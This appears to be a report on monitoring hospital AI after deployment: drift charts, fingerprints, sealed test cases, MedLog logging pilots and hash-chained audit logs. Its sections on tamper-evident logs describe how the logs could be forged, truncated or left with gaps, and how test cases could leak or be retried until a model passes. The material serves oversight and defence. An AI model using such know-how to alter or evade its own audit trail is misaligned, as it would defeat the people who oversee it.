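Here xₜ is the latest result, such as the number of bleeds missed this month, and μ is its expected value. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the chart resets to zero whenever the sum would be negative. The hospital investigates when S passes a warning level, h.

Suppose the detector normally misses 3 of the 30 bleeds the hospital sees each month. The standard deviation, which measures ordinary month-to-month variation, is about 1.64. If k is half the standard deviation and h is four times it, then k is about 0.8 and h about 6.6.

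| Month | Bleeds missed | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.8 |

None of these months looks alarming by itself, but the chart gives a warning in the fourth. A lower threshold h would bring the warning sooner but also cause more false alarms.

The University Hospital of Bern used the same two multiples to monitor an intensive-care model that predicts organ failure. Noori and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's AUROC for men and for women over successive 18-day periods. In early February 2026, the gap in predictions of circulatory failure reached 0.311, briefly passing the warning level. They concluded that the spike probably came from small numbers of patients. They had also estimated the normal variation from only two periods, which makes any warning level unreliable.

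A hospital should decide in advance what result would make it act, because a bad result is then harder to excuse. According to *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, one cancer centre keeps a model in use only if its AUROC stays within 0.10 of the original value, overall and in groups defined by characteristics such as sex, race and type of cancer. That limit is generous, since a model's AUROC could fall from 0.85 to 0.75 and the model would remain in use.

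### False alarms and harmless changes

Testing many inputs for drift produces false alarms. If a hospital tests 48 inputs, the number in Clalit's model, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, it should expect an average of 2.4 false alarms every time it runs the tests. If the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one is 91%. Weekly tests would produce about 125 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them.

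The hospital could divide the 5% by 48 and flag an input only if chance would produce such a large difference no more than about once in a thousand tests. This would cause few false alarms but might miss small, real changes. Other methods limit the share of alarms that are false, which usually makes them more sensitive when the hospital tests many inputs.

A real change may also be harmless. With 100,000 patients in each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flags any gap above 0.006, so it would detect a difference in ages far too small to affect care. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose following a detected change with a second test, which asks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, τ:

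M_old − M_new > τ

M can be any measure of performance, such as sensitivity. Clinicians choose τ based on how large a drop in performance would matter to patients. The second test needs labels, so a hospital can use the cheap tests on inputs to help decide when to pay for labels.

An average can hide a serious loss of accuracy in a small group. In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error barely affected the overall results. Checking more groups would find more such errors, but it would also cause more false alarms and leave fewer patients in each comparison.

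Some labels arrive too late to prevent much harm. If a model predicts death within six months, the hospital can't fully score its 1 January predictions until July. A model that became inaccurate in January could mislead doctors for half a year before the hospital had complete outcomes for even one day's patients. Checks on inputs and outputs can give an earlier warning, but *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measures should trigger action and how to audit models when labels are late or scarce.

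### When good care makes a model look worse

If doctors act on a prediction and prevent the harm, the prediction looks wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. Now 30 patients deteriorate, 20 of whom the model had flagged. Its measured sensitivity has fallen to 67% and its positive predictive value to 20%, although the model is as good as before.

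A hospital that switched the model off because of these figures would lose a tool that had prevented 20 patients from deteriorating. Retraining the model on the new data could also be dangerous, because unless the hospital accounted for the treatment, the new version might learn that patients like those 40 were fairly safe. This problem affects predictions of future events much more than detection, since a bleed on a scan is still there for an auditor to find, whatever the doctor does next.

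One remedy is to measure accuracy in a silent trial, before clinicians see the predictions. But the result becomes outdated, and a hospital can't keep hiding a useful warning just to measure its accuracy. The Bern model is part of a trial in which sections of the intensive care unit alternate between periods with and without its alerts. If a hospital kept a model running unseen during the periods without alerts, it could measure the model's accuracy on patients whose care the alerts hadn't affected.

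Predictions can change a model's inputs as well. In Bern, clinicians ordered a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of the alarms studied and 60% of the comparison times. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the clinicians may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. If the alarms prompted the tests, a check on inputs could flag a change that the model had caused.

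### Language models

A hospital can check a language model's patient summaries by counting specific errors, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy or a test result that doesn't appear in the record. Whether a scan shows a bleed has one right answer, but two good summaries of the same patient may share few sentences, so comparing the model's summary word for word with a doctor's would penalise harmless differences.

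*Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI that drafts notes from consultations, suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before they read the AI's. Comparing the two could reveal details that the AI regularly omits, such as a patient's worries or home circumstances. The article also suggests checking notes from especially important conversations, such as when a patient learns of a serious diagnosis, and asking patients for feedback.

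Sampling 1 in 20 notes finds common faults much faster than rare ones. If the share of notes with a dangerous error rose from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to check about 391 notes to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 1 in 20, reaching that number would take about 7,800 consultations. A large hospital might have that many in a week or two, but a single doctor would need more than a year.

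Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree takes less work than methods that need labels. At the University of California San Diego's hospitals, a language model answered questions from patient records for a report on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found that its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, but 86.4% on whether there was an infection, which required more interpretation of the notes. A fall in agreement could be an early sign of trouble, but high agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

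A language model on a hospital's own server stays the same until the hospital changes it, so evidence that online models change over time doesn't transfer directly to it. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave different answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later, but OpenAI ran that model and could alter it without telling the researchers. A local model's advice can still become outdated when guidelines change. Staff may also rewrite its instructions or connect it to new documents, so the hospital needs to monitor the whole system.

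### How often hospitals check

In the American survey for 2024, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported monitoring models after introducing them. That figure doesn't show how many had enough labelled cases to detect a fall in accuracy.

A more recent finding looks much worse. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. This doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". A hospital's engineers might have tracked errors without clinicians, or the researchers might have left oversight out of their papers. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen or how oversight was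 defined.

Dolin and colleagues cite another review, which found that the makers of only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Published examples of hospital monitoring are also scarce. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study of a proposed monitoring service, found only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

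These findings suggest that many hospitals do some monitoring but few have published evidence that it would detect a loss of accuracy. Lack of equipment may be one reason. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that some British hospitals don't yet have software that can search reports on a large scale, and recommends that they review a smaller sample by hand. But a hospital that scans ten heads a day would need almost a year to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, even if it checked every scan.

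## Checking the installed model with fingerprints and known test cases

Staff can confirm that the server holds the model they approved and run cases with known answers to see whether the whole system still handles them correctly. These checks take hours and don't require any patient data to leave the hospital, while auditing patients' scans for drift can take months.

### What a fingerprint proves

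A model fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the model's files. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code whatever the file size. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different code, and two different files will practically never share a code by accident.

The developer computes the model's fingerprint at release and publishes it. The hospital then computes the fingerprint of the copy on its server and compares the two. On an air-gapped machine, a technician can read the fingerprint off the screen and check it against a printed sheet. The fingerprint contains nothing about patients, so the hospital can also include it in an incident report. Each size of DeepSeek-R1 has its own files and therefore its own fingerprint, so the fingerprint identifies the model far better than the name does.

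A fingerprint mismatch doesn't always mean something is wrong. Hospitals often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on a cheaper server. The compressed copy has a different fingerprint, which shows that the files differ but not whether the copy works almost as well as the original or noticeably worse.

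A match doesn't prove the model will behave as it did in testing, either. Kadoury and colleagues ran the same imaging models with different versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Some versions processed the images differently, and the results were inconsistent. The parameters were identical, so a fingerprint of the model alone would have matched every time.

### Recording the rest of the system

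A hospital therefore needs a record of everything else that affects the output. It can save this record when it approves the system, then have a program check the live settings against it every night.

| What to record | How to check it | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Bits per parameter | Make errors more common |
| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | Fingerprint of the text | Make summaries leave out borderline results |
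| Documents the model searches | List with dates, and a fingerprint of each fixed collection | Bring back an outdated dosing guideline |
| Threshold for a positive result | The number itself | Make a detector flag too few scans |
| Supporting software | Version of each library, or one fingerprint for the whole package | Alter images before the model reads them |
| Scanner connection | Scanner software version, and the rules for which scans go to the model | Send the model scans it can't read properly |

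Patient records change all day, so they have no stable fingerprint. If an assistant searches them, the hospital can record the search rules instead.

British law already requires part of this. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, each entry must give the company, the brand, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version was installed. The threshold is not on that list, so two hospitals could have identical entries and use different thresholds. A mammography upgrade that tripled one AI tool's recall rate would not have required any change to the tool's own entry.

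Someone also has to check that the inventory matches what is on the server. When Kadoury and colleagues audited every model in their platform's inventory, they found several files of trained parameters missing. Some heart-ultrasound models couldn't be installed cleanly because they lacked a component, and one model's information sheet named the wrong type of scan. None of these models had reached clinicians.

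### Running cases with known answers

After the trouble with PyTorch, the Canadian team began shipping ten benchmark exams with each model. Before using the model, a hospital runs it on these exams and checks that the predictions match the developers'. The exams don't need diagnoses, because the hospital is checking only whether the output has changed.

Ten test cases are enough to find a large fault but not a subtle one. If a fault changes the output in a fraction q of cases, n randomly chosen cases will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

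| Share of cases the fault affects | Chance that 10 cases reveal it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Some updates have large effects. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. When staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. Comparing the versions on any two scans would probably have revealed the difference in counts.

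That comparison didn't show which version was right. To find out, a hospital needs cases with confirmed diagnoses, which an outside body could supply as a sealed set. The body would collect scans from other hospitals, remove the patients' identities, have experts confirm the diagnoses and send the set on an encrypted drive. The hospital would load the scans into its image archive under dummy names and send them to the model by the usual route. A scoring program on the drive would compare the outputs with the answers and print a one-page report with the scores, the model fingerprint and the settings. Staff could read the report before posting it, then wipe the drive.

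A sealed set also avoids the long wait for enough patients with the disease. A hospital could receive 69 scans with bleeds, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and 131 without. At 18 seconds a scan, roughly the average for the slowest of the three Montreal models, the whole set would take an hour.

Repeating the same set makes the test more sensitive still. If a detector with no randomness found 62 of the 69 bleeds at approval, it should find the same 62 every time. Even one different answer means something in the system has changed. With a language model, staff would have to ask each question several times and compare the share of correct answers.

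### Laboratories and phantoms

Clinical laboratories already work with sealed samples. In the United States, they must take part in proficiency testing for many common tests. An approved outside organisation typically sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory analyses them and returns its results for grading. The pass mark for most tests is 80%. A laboratory that fails two rounds out of three may have to stop offering the test.

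A single round of five samples can't distinguish a good laboratory from a mediocre one. A laboratory that gets 70% of samples right has a 53% chance of scoring at least four out of five. Regular rounds partly compensate for this, and pooling results across laboratories also helps locate faults. If only one laboratory gets a wrong value, the fault is probably local, but if every laboratory with the same test kit gets it, the kit is the likely cause. Comparing scores from many hospitals could similarly help separate a badly installed model from a bad release.

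Proficiency testing has shown regulators where laboratory testing is weak. When the federal rules began to cover doctors' offices in the 1990s, laboratories in those offices failed more often than hospital laboratories. It is harder to tell how much the programme improved accuracy, because nearly every laboratory has to take part and there are few outside the programme to compare them with.

Radiology departments test their scanners with phantoms, objects with known contents that staff scan in place of a patient. For decades, American mammography clinics have used a plastic block containing 16 test objects that imitate fibres, clusters of specks and lumps. Staff must be able to see a minimum number of each type on the image. If they can't, the clinic has to correct the problem before it examines another patient with that machine. Phantom scores rose between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s,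 as accreditation spread and then became compulsory in 1994. Equipment also improved in those years, so the rise can't all be attributed to accreditation.

### Paragon's proposal

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes reusing the labelled cases on which a manufacturer tests its AI device before the FDA authorises it. With the hospital's permission, the manufacturer would run the same cases on the installed device after one, three, six and twelve months and then once a year. The hospital would see the full results but not the device's code, and the manufacturer would not see any patient data. The labels and the pass mark already exist, so nobody would need to pay experts to create new ones.

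Paragon, a policy advocate, designed the scheme to limit the cost of regulation. Participation would be voluntary. Paragon expects manufacturers and hospitals to join partly to reduce their legal liability. It also suggests that the FDA could make it easier to bring a device to market if the maker committed to monitoring. The paper reports no trial of the scheme and lists pilots among the next steps.

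Paragon proposes these repeat tests for adaptive AI, which keeps learning from new data after installation. Most models on a hospital's own server are frozen, and for language models Paragon proposes monitoring results on real patients instead. But its testing schedule could also work for frozen models, since a hospital may change their settings or the software around them, and the tests would then check the installation more than the model.

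An adaptive model, which learns from the cases it processes, might learn the test cases if they are reused, unless the manufacturer kept them out of the model's training. The paper doesn't address this risk. The manufacturer would also be repeating its own test against its own pass mark, whereas a laboratory's samples come from an independent organisation.

Annual testing could also leave a fault undetected for almost a year if an update goes wrong the week after the test. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends validation after every upgrade, including upgrades to scanners and image-processing software. A hospital could run a short test after each change and a longer one every year.

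Paragon also considered a system modelled on laboratory regulation, in which each hospital would have its own accredited unit to validate AI. It objected that most hospitals lack the staff, that many would repeat the same work, and that they would have no clear way to share their findings. These are good objections to making every hospital write its own tests, but they apply much less to a sealed set of test cases that comes with answers and a scoring program.

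### Accreditation in radiology

The American College of Radiology, a professional society with more than 40,000 members, has begun to build checks on installed AI into accreditation. In June 2024, it started ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme less formal than accreditation. To qualify, a site had to keep a detailed inventory of its algorithms and monitor their performance, among other requirements (American College of Radiology, 2024). In 2026, the College's council approved a practice parameter, its term for a statement of good practice. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) summarises the steps, which include testing each tool before use and setting rules for when to stop using it.

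On 1 December 2026, the College announced a full accreditation programme, which will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will assess how sites test AI locally, train staff and monitor performance. It will cover AI that the FDA regulates and some that it doesn't.

The underlying standard is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the text that went to the council, sites should record each model's version or build, its operating environment, the rules that send scans to it and its acceptance test results. This is close to the configuration record described above, but it doesn't include a fingerprint. For the acceptance test, sites should agree on the pass mark in advance and use their own scans from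 a variety of machines. Local scans are better than a sealed set for finding out whether a model suits local patients, but they give outsiders no common score for comparing hospitals.

The College also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports. Sites send it de-identified data, so a hospital that lets no data out couldn't use it. A sealed set of test cases would suit such a hospital better. The College has long accredited mammography clinics using phantoms, and it could add a sealed set to the programme without waiting for a new law.

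### What known cases miss

Running known test cases is a good way to find faulty updates, wrong thresholds and incompatible software. It can also reveal some hardware faults that a fingerprint check would miss, such as a memory chip that corrupts the parameters after the server has loaded them from an intact file.

Known test cases can't detect a change in the hospital's own patients, because the test patients stay the same. They also don't show whether doctors read the output, misunderstand it or follow it when it is wrong.

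Stored test images can also miss changes in the software that processes images between the scanner and the model. If the breast-screening site had run a sealed set of stored mammograms after its upgrade, those images would already have been processed by the older software. The AI would have given its usual answers and passed, even though it was flagging far too many new patients. A phantom wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an image of a plastic block can look fine to a physicist without showing how the AI will respond to breast tissue. To cover this gap, the site could keep unprocessed image data from past patients, process it with the upgraded software and run the AI on the results.

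The same principle applies to language models. A test that pasted a complete record straight into the model would have missed the indexing fault that left pathology results out of the Brussels summary. A test using a dummy patient, with results sent through the laboratory system as they are for real patients, could have exposed it.

### Special treatment and leaked cases

Hospitals might treat test cases differently from real ones, as laboratories have done. In the 1980s, the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised test samples to drug-testing laboratories and concluded that the laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. US rules now require laboratories to handle test samples like patients' samples, and a laboratory that deliberately sends test samples to another laboratory for analysis can lose its certificate.

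Staff could rerun the test until the model passed or switch to a better model for the day, although the model itself can't take extra care during a test as a technician can. The scoring program could allow only one attempt and record the model's fingerprint and settings. An inspector could then compare these with the hospital's records from the weeks before and after the test. The outside body could also mix test cases with ordinary work, as the drug study did, but the hospital would then need a way to stop dummy patients from triggering real alerts or taking up a radiologist's time.

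Leaked cases are a more serious problem. If a developer trains a model on the test set, even by accident, the model may memorize the answers and score well without reading new scans any better. Using new cases in every round would prevent this, but it would cost more and make results harder to compare over time.

One compromise is to include both old and new cases. Suppose a model gets 95% of 200 old cases right but only 85% of 200 new ones. The gap is too large to put down to chance (z = 3.3), so either the old cases have leaked or the new ones are harder. The body could find out which by giving both sets to radiologists who have seen neither.

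Fingerprints can also show that a model hasn't trained on the test scans. For example, a model whose fingerprint dates from March can't have trained on scans from April or later. A hospital that never updates its model could safely use the same test set for years, as long as nobody added the answers to the documents the model searches. After an update, the outside body would need to include cases the developer could not have seen.

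## Keeping local logs that can be trusted and kept private

Fingerprints and test cases describe a system as it is today. But an injury may be discovered months after the output that contributed to it, and by then the hospital may have updated the model, its instructions and the patient's record. To find out what happened, an investigator needs a log, a record the software writes each time it is used.

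Suppose a hospital's AI assistant drafts a discharge letter on 3 March, and the letter the doctor signs doesn't mention the patient's penicillin allergy. On 20 September, a GP relies on the letter and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The signed letter is still on file, but it doesn't show whether the assistant never received the allergy, received it and left it out, or included it in a draft that the doctor then shortened. The hospital can't choose a remedy until it knows which happened.

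### What a MedLog record contains

Noori and colleagues designed MedLog, a protocol for recording every use of a medical AI model. They took the idea from syslog, a standard that computer networks have long used to record events. Each MedLog record has nine fields.

| Field | What it holds | In the allergy case |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, server, time of the request and time the inputs were fetched | 3 March, 14:02 |
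| Model | Model and version, and any databases it searched | The version in use that day |
| User | The program that called the model and, if possible, the person behind it | The letter-writing tool and the doctor |
| Target | The patient or other subject | The patient |
| Inputs | Prompt and data, or pointers to them | The request for a letter |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved documents, confidence scores, reasoning steps | The passages the assistant found in the patient's record |
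| Outputs | What the user saw | The draft letter |
| Outcomes | What happened next | The reaction in September |
| Feedback | Ratings and comments | Any complaint from the doctor about the draft |

The investigator would start with the retrieved passages. If the allergy isn't among them, the search failed to find it. If it was retrieved but is missing from the draft, the model left it out. If it is in the draft, the doctor removed it.

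A log can point to data instead of copying it, which saves space and leaves fewer copies of sensitive material. In the Bern intensive-care pilot, each log entry pointed to cells in the hospital's research database. But a pointer is reliable only if the data behind it stays the same, and patient records keep changing. The hospital therefore needs to keep the version the model read, or at least a hash of it, which would reveal a later change.

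### How the record grows

The software builds each record from a series of messages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* defines five types: start, artifact, output, outcome and feedback. The start message creates an event number and records the model, user, patient and inputs. Later messages use the same number, so staff can add the September reaction to the March record without editing the earlier messages. If the model crashes before finishing, the start message still shows that someone tried to use it.

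When an assistant searches the record, drafts a letter and checks its own draft, each step gets its own event number and all three share a run number. The software can send log messages in the background, so logging doesn't delay an alarm. If the network fails, the software can store the messages on the device and send them later.

MedLog has two levels of detail. Compact records cover every use and suit routine monitoring. Detailed traces add the internal artifacts, and a hospital can collect them continuously, for a random sample, for risky cases or for a period after an update. A clinic with little equipment can start with just the header, model and outputs. Those fields would be enough to count uses and identify a faulty version, but not to explain the missing allergy.

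### Four pilots

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), published in June, describes the protocol as validated in four pilots. They differed greatly in size.

| Site | What the AI does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicts organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answers questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
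| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern model, BEACON, runs inside the hospital and updates its predictions of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. The log has one record for each update and covers an average of about 3.7 days per patient.

Clinicians had noticed that BEACON often raised alarms just after a patient arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, which made up only about 1% of the monitored time. These early alarms were uninformative, because patients who later had organ failure triggered them at about the same rate as patients who stayed stable. The hospital now withholds first-hour alarms from doctors, who are usually paying close attention to a new patient anyway. If the log keeps the withheld alarms, the hospital can check how often they came before a real emergency.

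The log also revealed a more dangerous fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Noori and colleagues looked at predictions from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the patient's last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. BEACON had apparently learned that doctors order tests more often when they are worried about a patient, so it partly treated an old result as a sign that the patient was well. A doctor could mistake the falling score for improvement.

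Some of that difference may have arisen because patients with old test results had probably looked healthier to their doctors, and their condition may have been harder to predict. Still, the finding is a strong argument for logging inputs as well as outputs, because a log of risk scores alone would have shown the scores falling without showing why. BEACON's developers had tested for the problem that lowered the scores before deployment and found only a small effect, but their test excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

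Over the whole pilot, the model's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, though only 64 of the patients were women.

Researchers found that the attendance model was less accurate during severe weather by matching the dates in the New York log with a public archive of storms, floods and heat waves. The model uses 22 inputs about the appointment and the patient's history, so a check on those inputs could easily have missed the problem. Patients missed 18.8% of appointments on ordinary days, and severe weather raised that share by an average of 5.5 percentage points. Accurate times and dates in a log let investigators test explanations that its designers hadn't considered.

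The log also showed that the New York model overestimated the increase in missed visits after staff changed an appointment. The predicted risk rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the actual rate rose by only 3.8.

In the Vietnamese pilot, the software ran on a laptop in the hospital and created a record only when the model estimated the probability of severe tetanus at above 50%. The log therefore included false alarms but left out the most important cases, where the model should have raised an alarm but did not. The log did show that alarms remained frequent while patients were recovering, probably because the training data contained few recovering patients.

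### Making changes visible

The pilots looked for patterns across many records, but when investigating a single injury, investigators also have to establish that nobody has altered the relevant record. MedLog's messages are write-once, so the AI software can't edit earlier entries, but a database administrator might still be able to.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the software computes a SHA-256 hash for each entry from the new record and the previous entry's hash:

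hashₙ = SHA-256(hashₙ₋₁ and recordₙ)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value because no entry comes before it. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash in order and reports the first one that doesn't match.

A much simpler rule shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the predicted risk, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100.

| Entry | Time | Predicted risk | Calculation | Hash |
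|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | 35% | 100 × 37 + 35 = 3,735 | 735 |
| 2 | 09:05 | 82% | 735 × 37 + 82 = 27,277 | 277 |
| 3 | 09:10 | 79% | 277 × 37 + 79 = 10,328 | 328 |

Suppose staff ignored the alarm at 09:05, and someone later changes 82% to 12% to hide it. The second hash should now be 207, but the log still has 277. If the forger corrects that too, the third hash should be 738, but the log has 328. The forger has to recompute every later hash to make the chain consistent again.

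With only 1,000 possible hashes, different records would often share one. SHA-256 avoids this, and it covers the whole record, so changing a time or a name would also break the chain. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that each entry took tens of microseconds and that the software caught every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials. At 50 microseconds each, logging all of Bern's records would take about 11 seconds.

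Late additions fit easily into a chain. The September reaction becomes a new entry at the end that has the same event number as the March letter, and the March entries don't change.

### Why the latest hash must leave the hospital

A hash chain alone can't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it undetected. In the example, the forger could change the second entry and recompute the third, and the new chain would end in 738 and pass every internal check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Computing the hashes with a secret key helps against a forger who can edit the log but doesn't have the key, though not against an administrator who has access to both.

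Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, would pass its own check after such a deletion.

The hospital can make both tricks detectable by regularly giving the latest hash and the number of entries to a body it doesn't control, such as a regulator or an accreditation body. If that body has 328 on file as the hash of entry 3, it can tell that a chain giving 738 for that entry is false and that a chain with only two entries is too short.

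An air-gapped hospital can do this on paper. Every Friday, the server prints the date, the number of entries and the latest hash. Two staff members sign the sheet and post it to the outside body, which stamps it with the date and files it. The sheet contains no patient information. A barcode on it would prevent typing errors when someone checks it later. The hospital could instead write the same information to a write-once disc, but with paper nobody has to connect anything to the server.

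Someone could still rewrite entries made since the last sheet was printed. With weekly sheets, that could be up to a week of entries, so a hospital should also print one as soon as it learns of a serious incident.

The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every use. If someone turns logging off for a night, the next morning's entry follows the previous evening's with no break in the chain. Staff can look for gaps by comparing the log with other records, for example by checking the number of times the bleed detector ran against the number of head scans in the image archive. Kadoury and colleagues designed their Canadian platform to give a reason whenever a model doesn't run on a study, which makes an unexplained gap easier to spot.

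A hash also can't restore a deleted record, so the hospital needs an encrypted copy of the log on another machine, preferably one managed by a different administrator.

### Detail and exposure

The record used to explain the missing allergy also contains parts of the patient's notes, the doctor's name and the draft letter. If a hospital logs every use in that much detail, it creates a second store of sensitive patient data and a history of how staff responded to the AI. Noori and colleagues expect such logging to generate gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital every day.

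| What the log keeps | What it reveals about the missing allergy | What a thief would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and model version | Which version wrote the draft | Almost nothing about patients |
| The above, a patient code and the draft | Whether the draft mentioned the allergy | One letter's worth of medical details |
| All of the above and the retrieved passages | Whether the search or the model lost the allergy | Potentially much of the patient's history |

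Replacing names with pseudonyms, such as random codes, reduces the harm if the logs are stolen. The hospital keeps the list that links codes to patients on another system, and a separate list for staff. If different people hold the keys to the two lists, no single person can look up both the patient and the doctor. Pseudonyms protect short, structured records much better than free text, because a letter about a rare disease may identify the patient even without a name, and a doctor may type the patient's name into the prompt.

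*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that a record's size can reveal what kind of data it contains even when the record is encrypted, because images and long clinical notes take up more space.

Hash chains create another privacy problem, because deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Keeping patient data out of the chain solves this. *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things* (2026) describes a protocol that stores names and other personal details separately, and suggests using a pseudonym or a hash of the sensitive fields if the log has to refer to them. The hospital can then delete the details without breaking the chain.

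A plain hash of a patient number offers little protection, because a computer can hash every possible ten-digit number in less than a day and find the match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, store that value with the sensitive record, and delete both together.

### Keeping details for only some cases

Hospitals can store less sensitive data by keeping detailed traces only for risky cases, such as scans on which the radiologist disagreed with the AI. Noori and colleagues warn that this favours cases that someone already considers unusual, so it may miss failures that develop slowly in routine cases. Also keeping detailed traces for a random sample of the other cases would help.

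Sampling works better for finding patterns than for explaining one injury. Suppose a hospital keeps a detailed trace of every scan on which the AI and the radiologist disagree, and of a random 2% of the others. If both miss a tumour, there is only a 2% chance that the log has a detailed trace of that scan.

For a scan reader, the hospital can largely avoid this problem. The compact record can contain the model's fingerprint, its settings and a pointer to the stored scan, so an investigator can rerun the case and recreate the details. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, so the hospital should keep every draft that a doctor saw and a list of the exact document versions the model received. The list takes far less space than copies of the documents, but it is only useful if the patient-record system keeps old versions.

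### Who may read the log

Different people need different parts of the log, and few need names. One workable arrangement would be:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Staff who monitor accuracy | Compact records with pseudonyms |
| Incident investigator | The full record of one case, after a second person approves |
| Head of department | Totals, without figures for individual staff |
| Patient | Entries about their own care |
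| Manufacturer's engineer | The technical record of one case, on site and without names |

The system should also record who reads the log. Looking for misuse requires some access to staff entries. Totals that leave the hospital may need added noise to protect patients in small groups.

Staff have reason to care about these rules. A log like Vietnam's, which recorded whether clinicians handled or ignored each alert, could help a hospital find out why they ignore so many, but a manager could also use it to discipline a nurse. If staff expect that, they may click on every alert without reading it, which would make the log look better without improving care. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in the body that governs the log.

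Manufacturers worry that someone with enough logged inputs and outputs could train an imitation of a commercial model. Hospitals can address this through contract terms and limits on bulk exports. Researchers in Bern exported coded, encrypted records for analysis at a secure computing centre at ETH Zurich. A hospital that lets no patient-level data out would have to do the same analysis on its own machines.

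### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the log must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so the maker of a bleed detector will have to work out which events to record.

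Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, that covers logging for monitoring by manufacturers and deployers. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logs. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on its page *Artificial intelligence*, along with a European version still in final draft.

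The provider and the deployer, here the hospital, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* describes the hospital's. When a system runs locally and sends nothing back, the hospital controls the logs, so the duty falls on the hospital alone.

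Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these don't apply to AI medical devices until August 2028. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26, for devices where device law already gives equal protection. A hospital could therefore still have to keep its logs even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duty to provide logging. Most systems that hospitals build for themselves will probably be exempt from all three articles.

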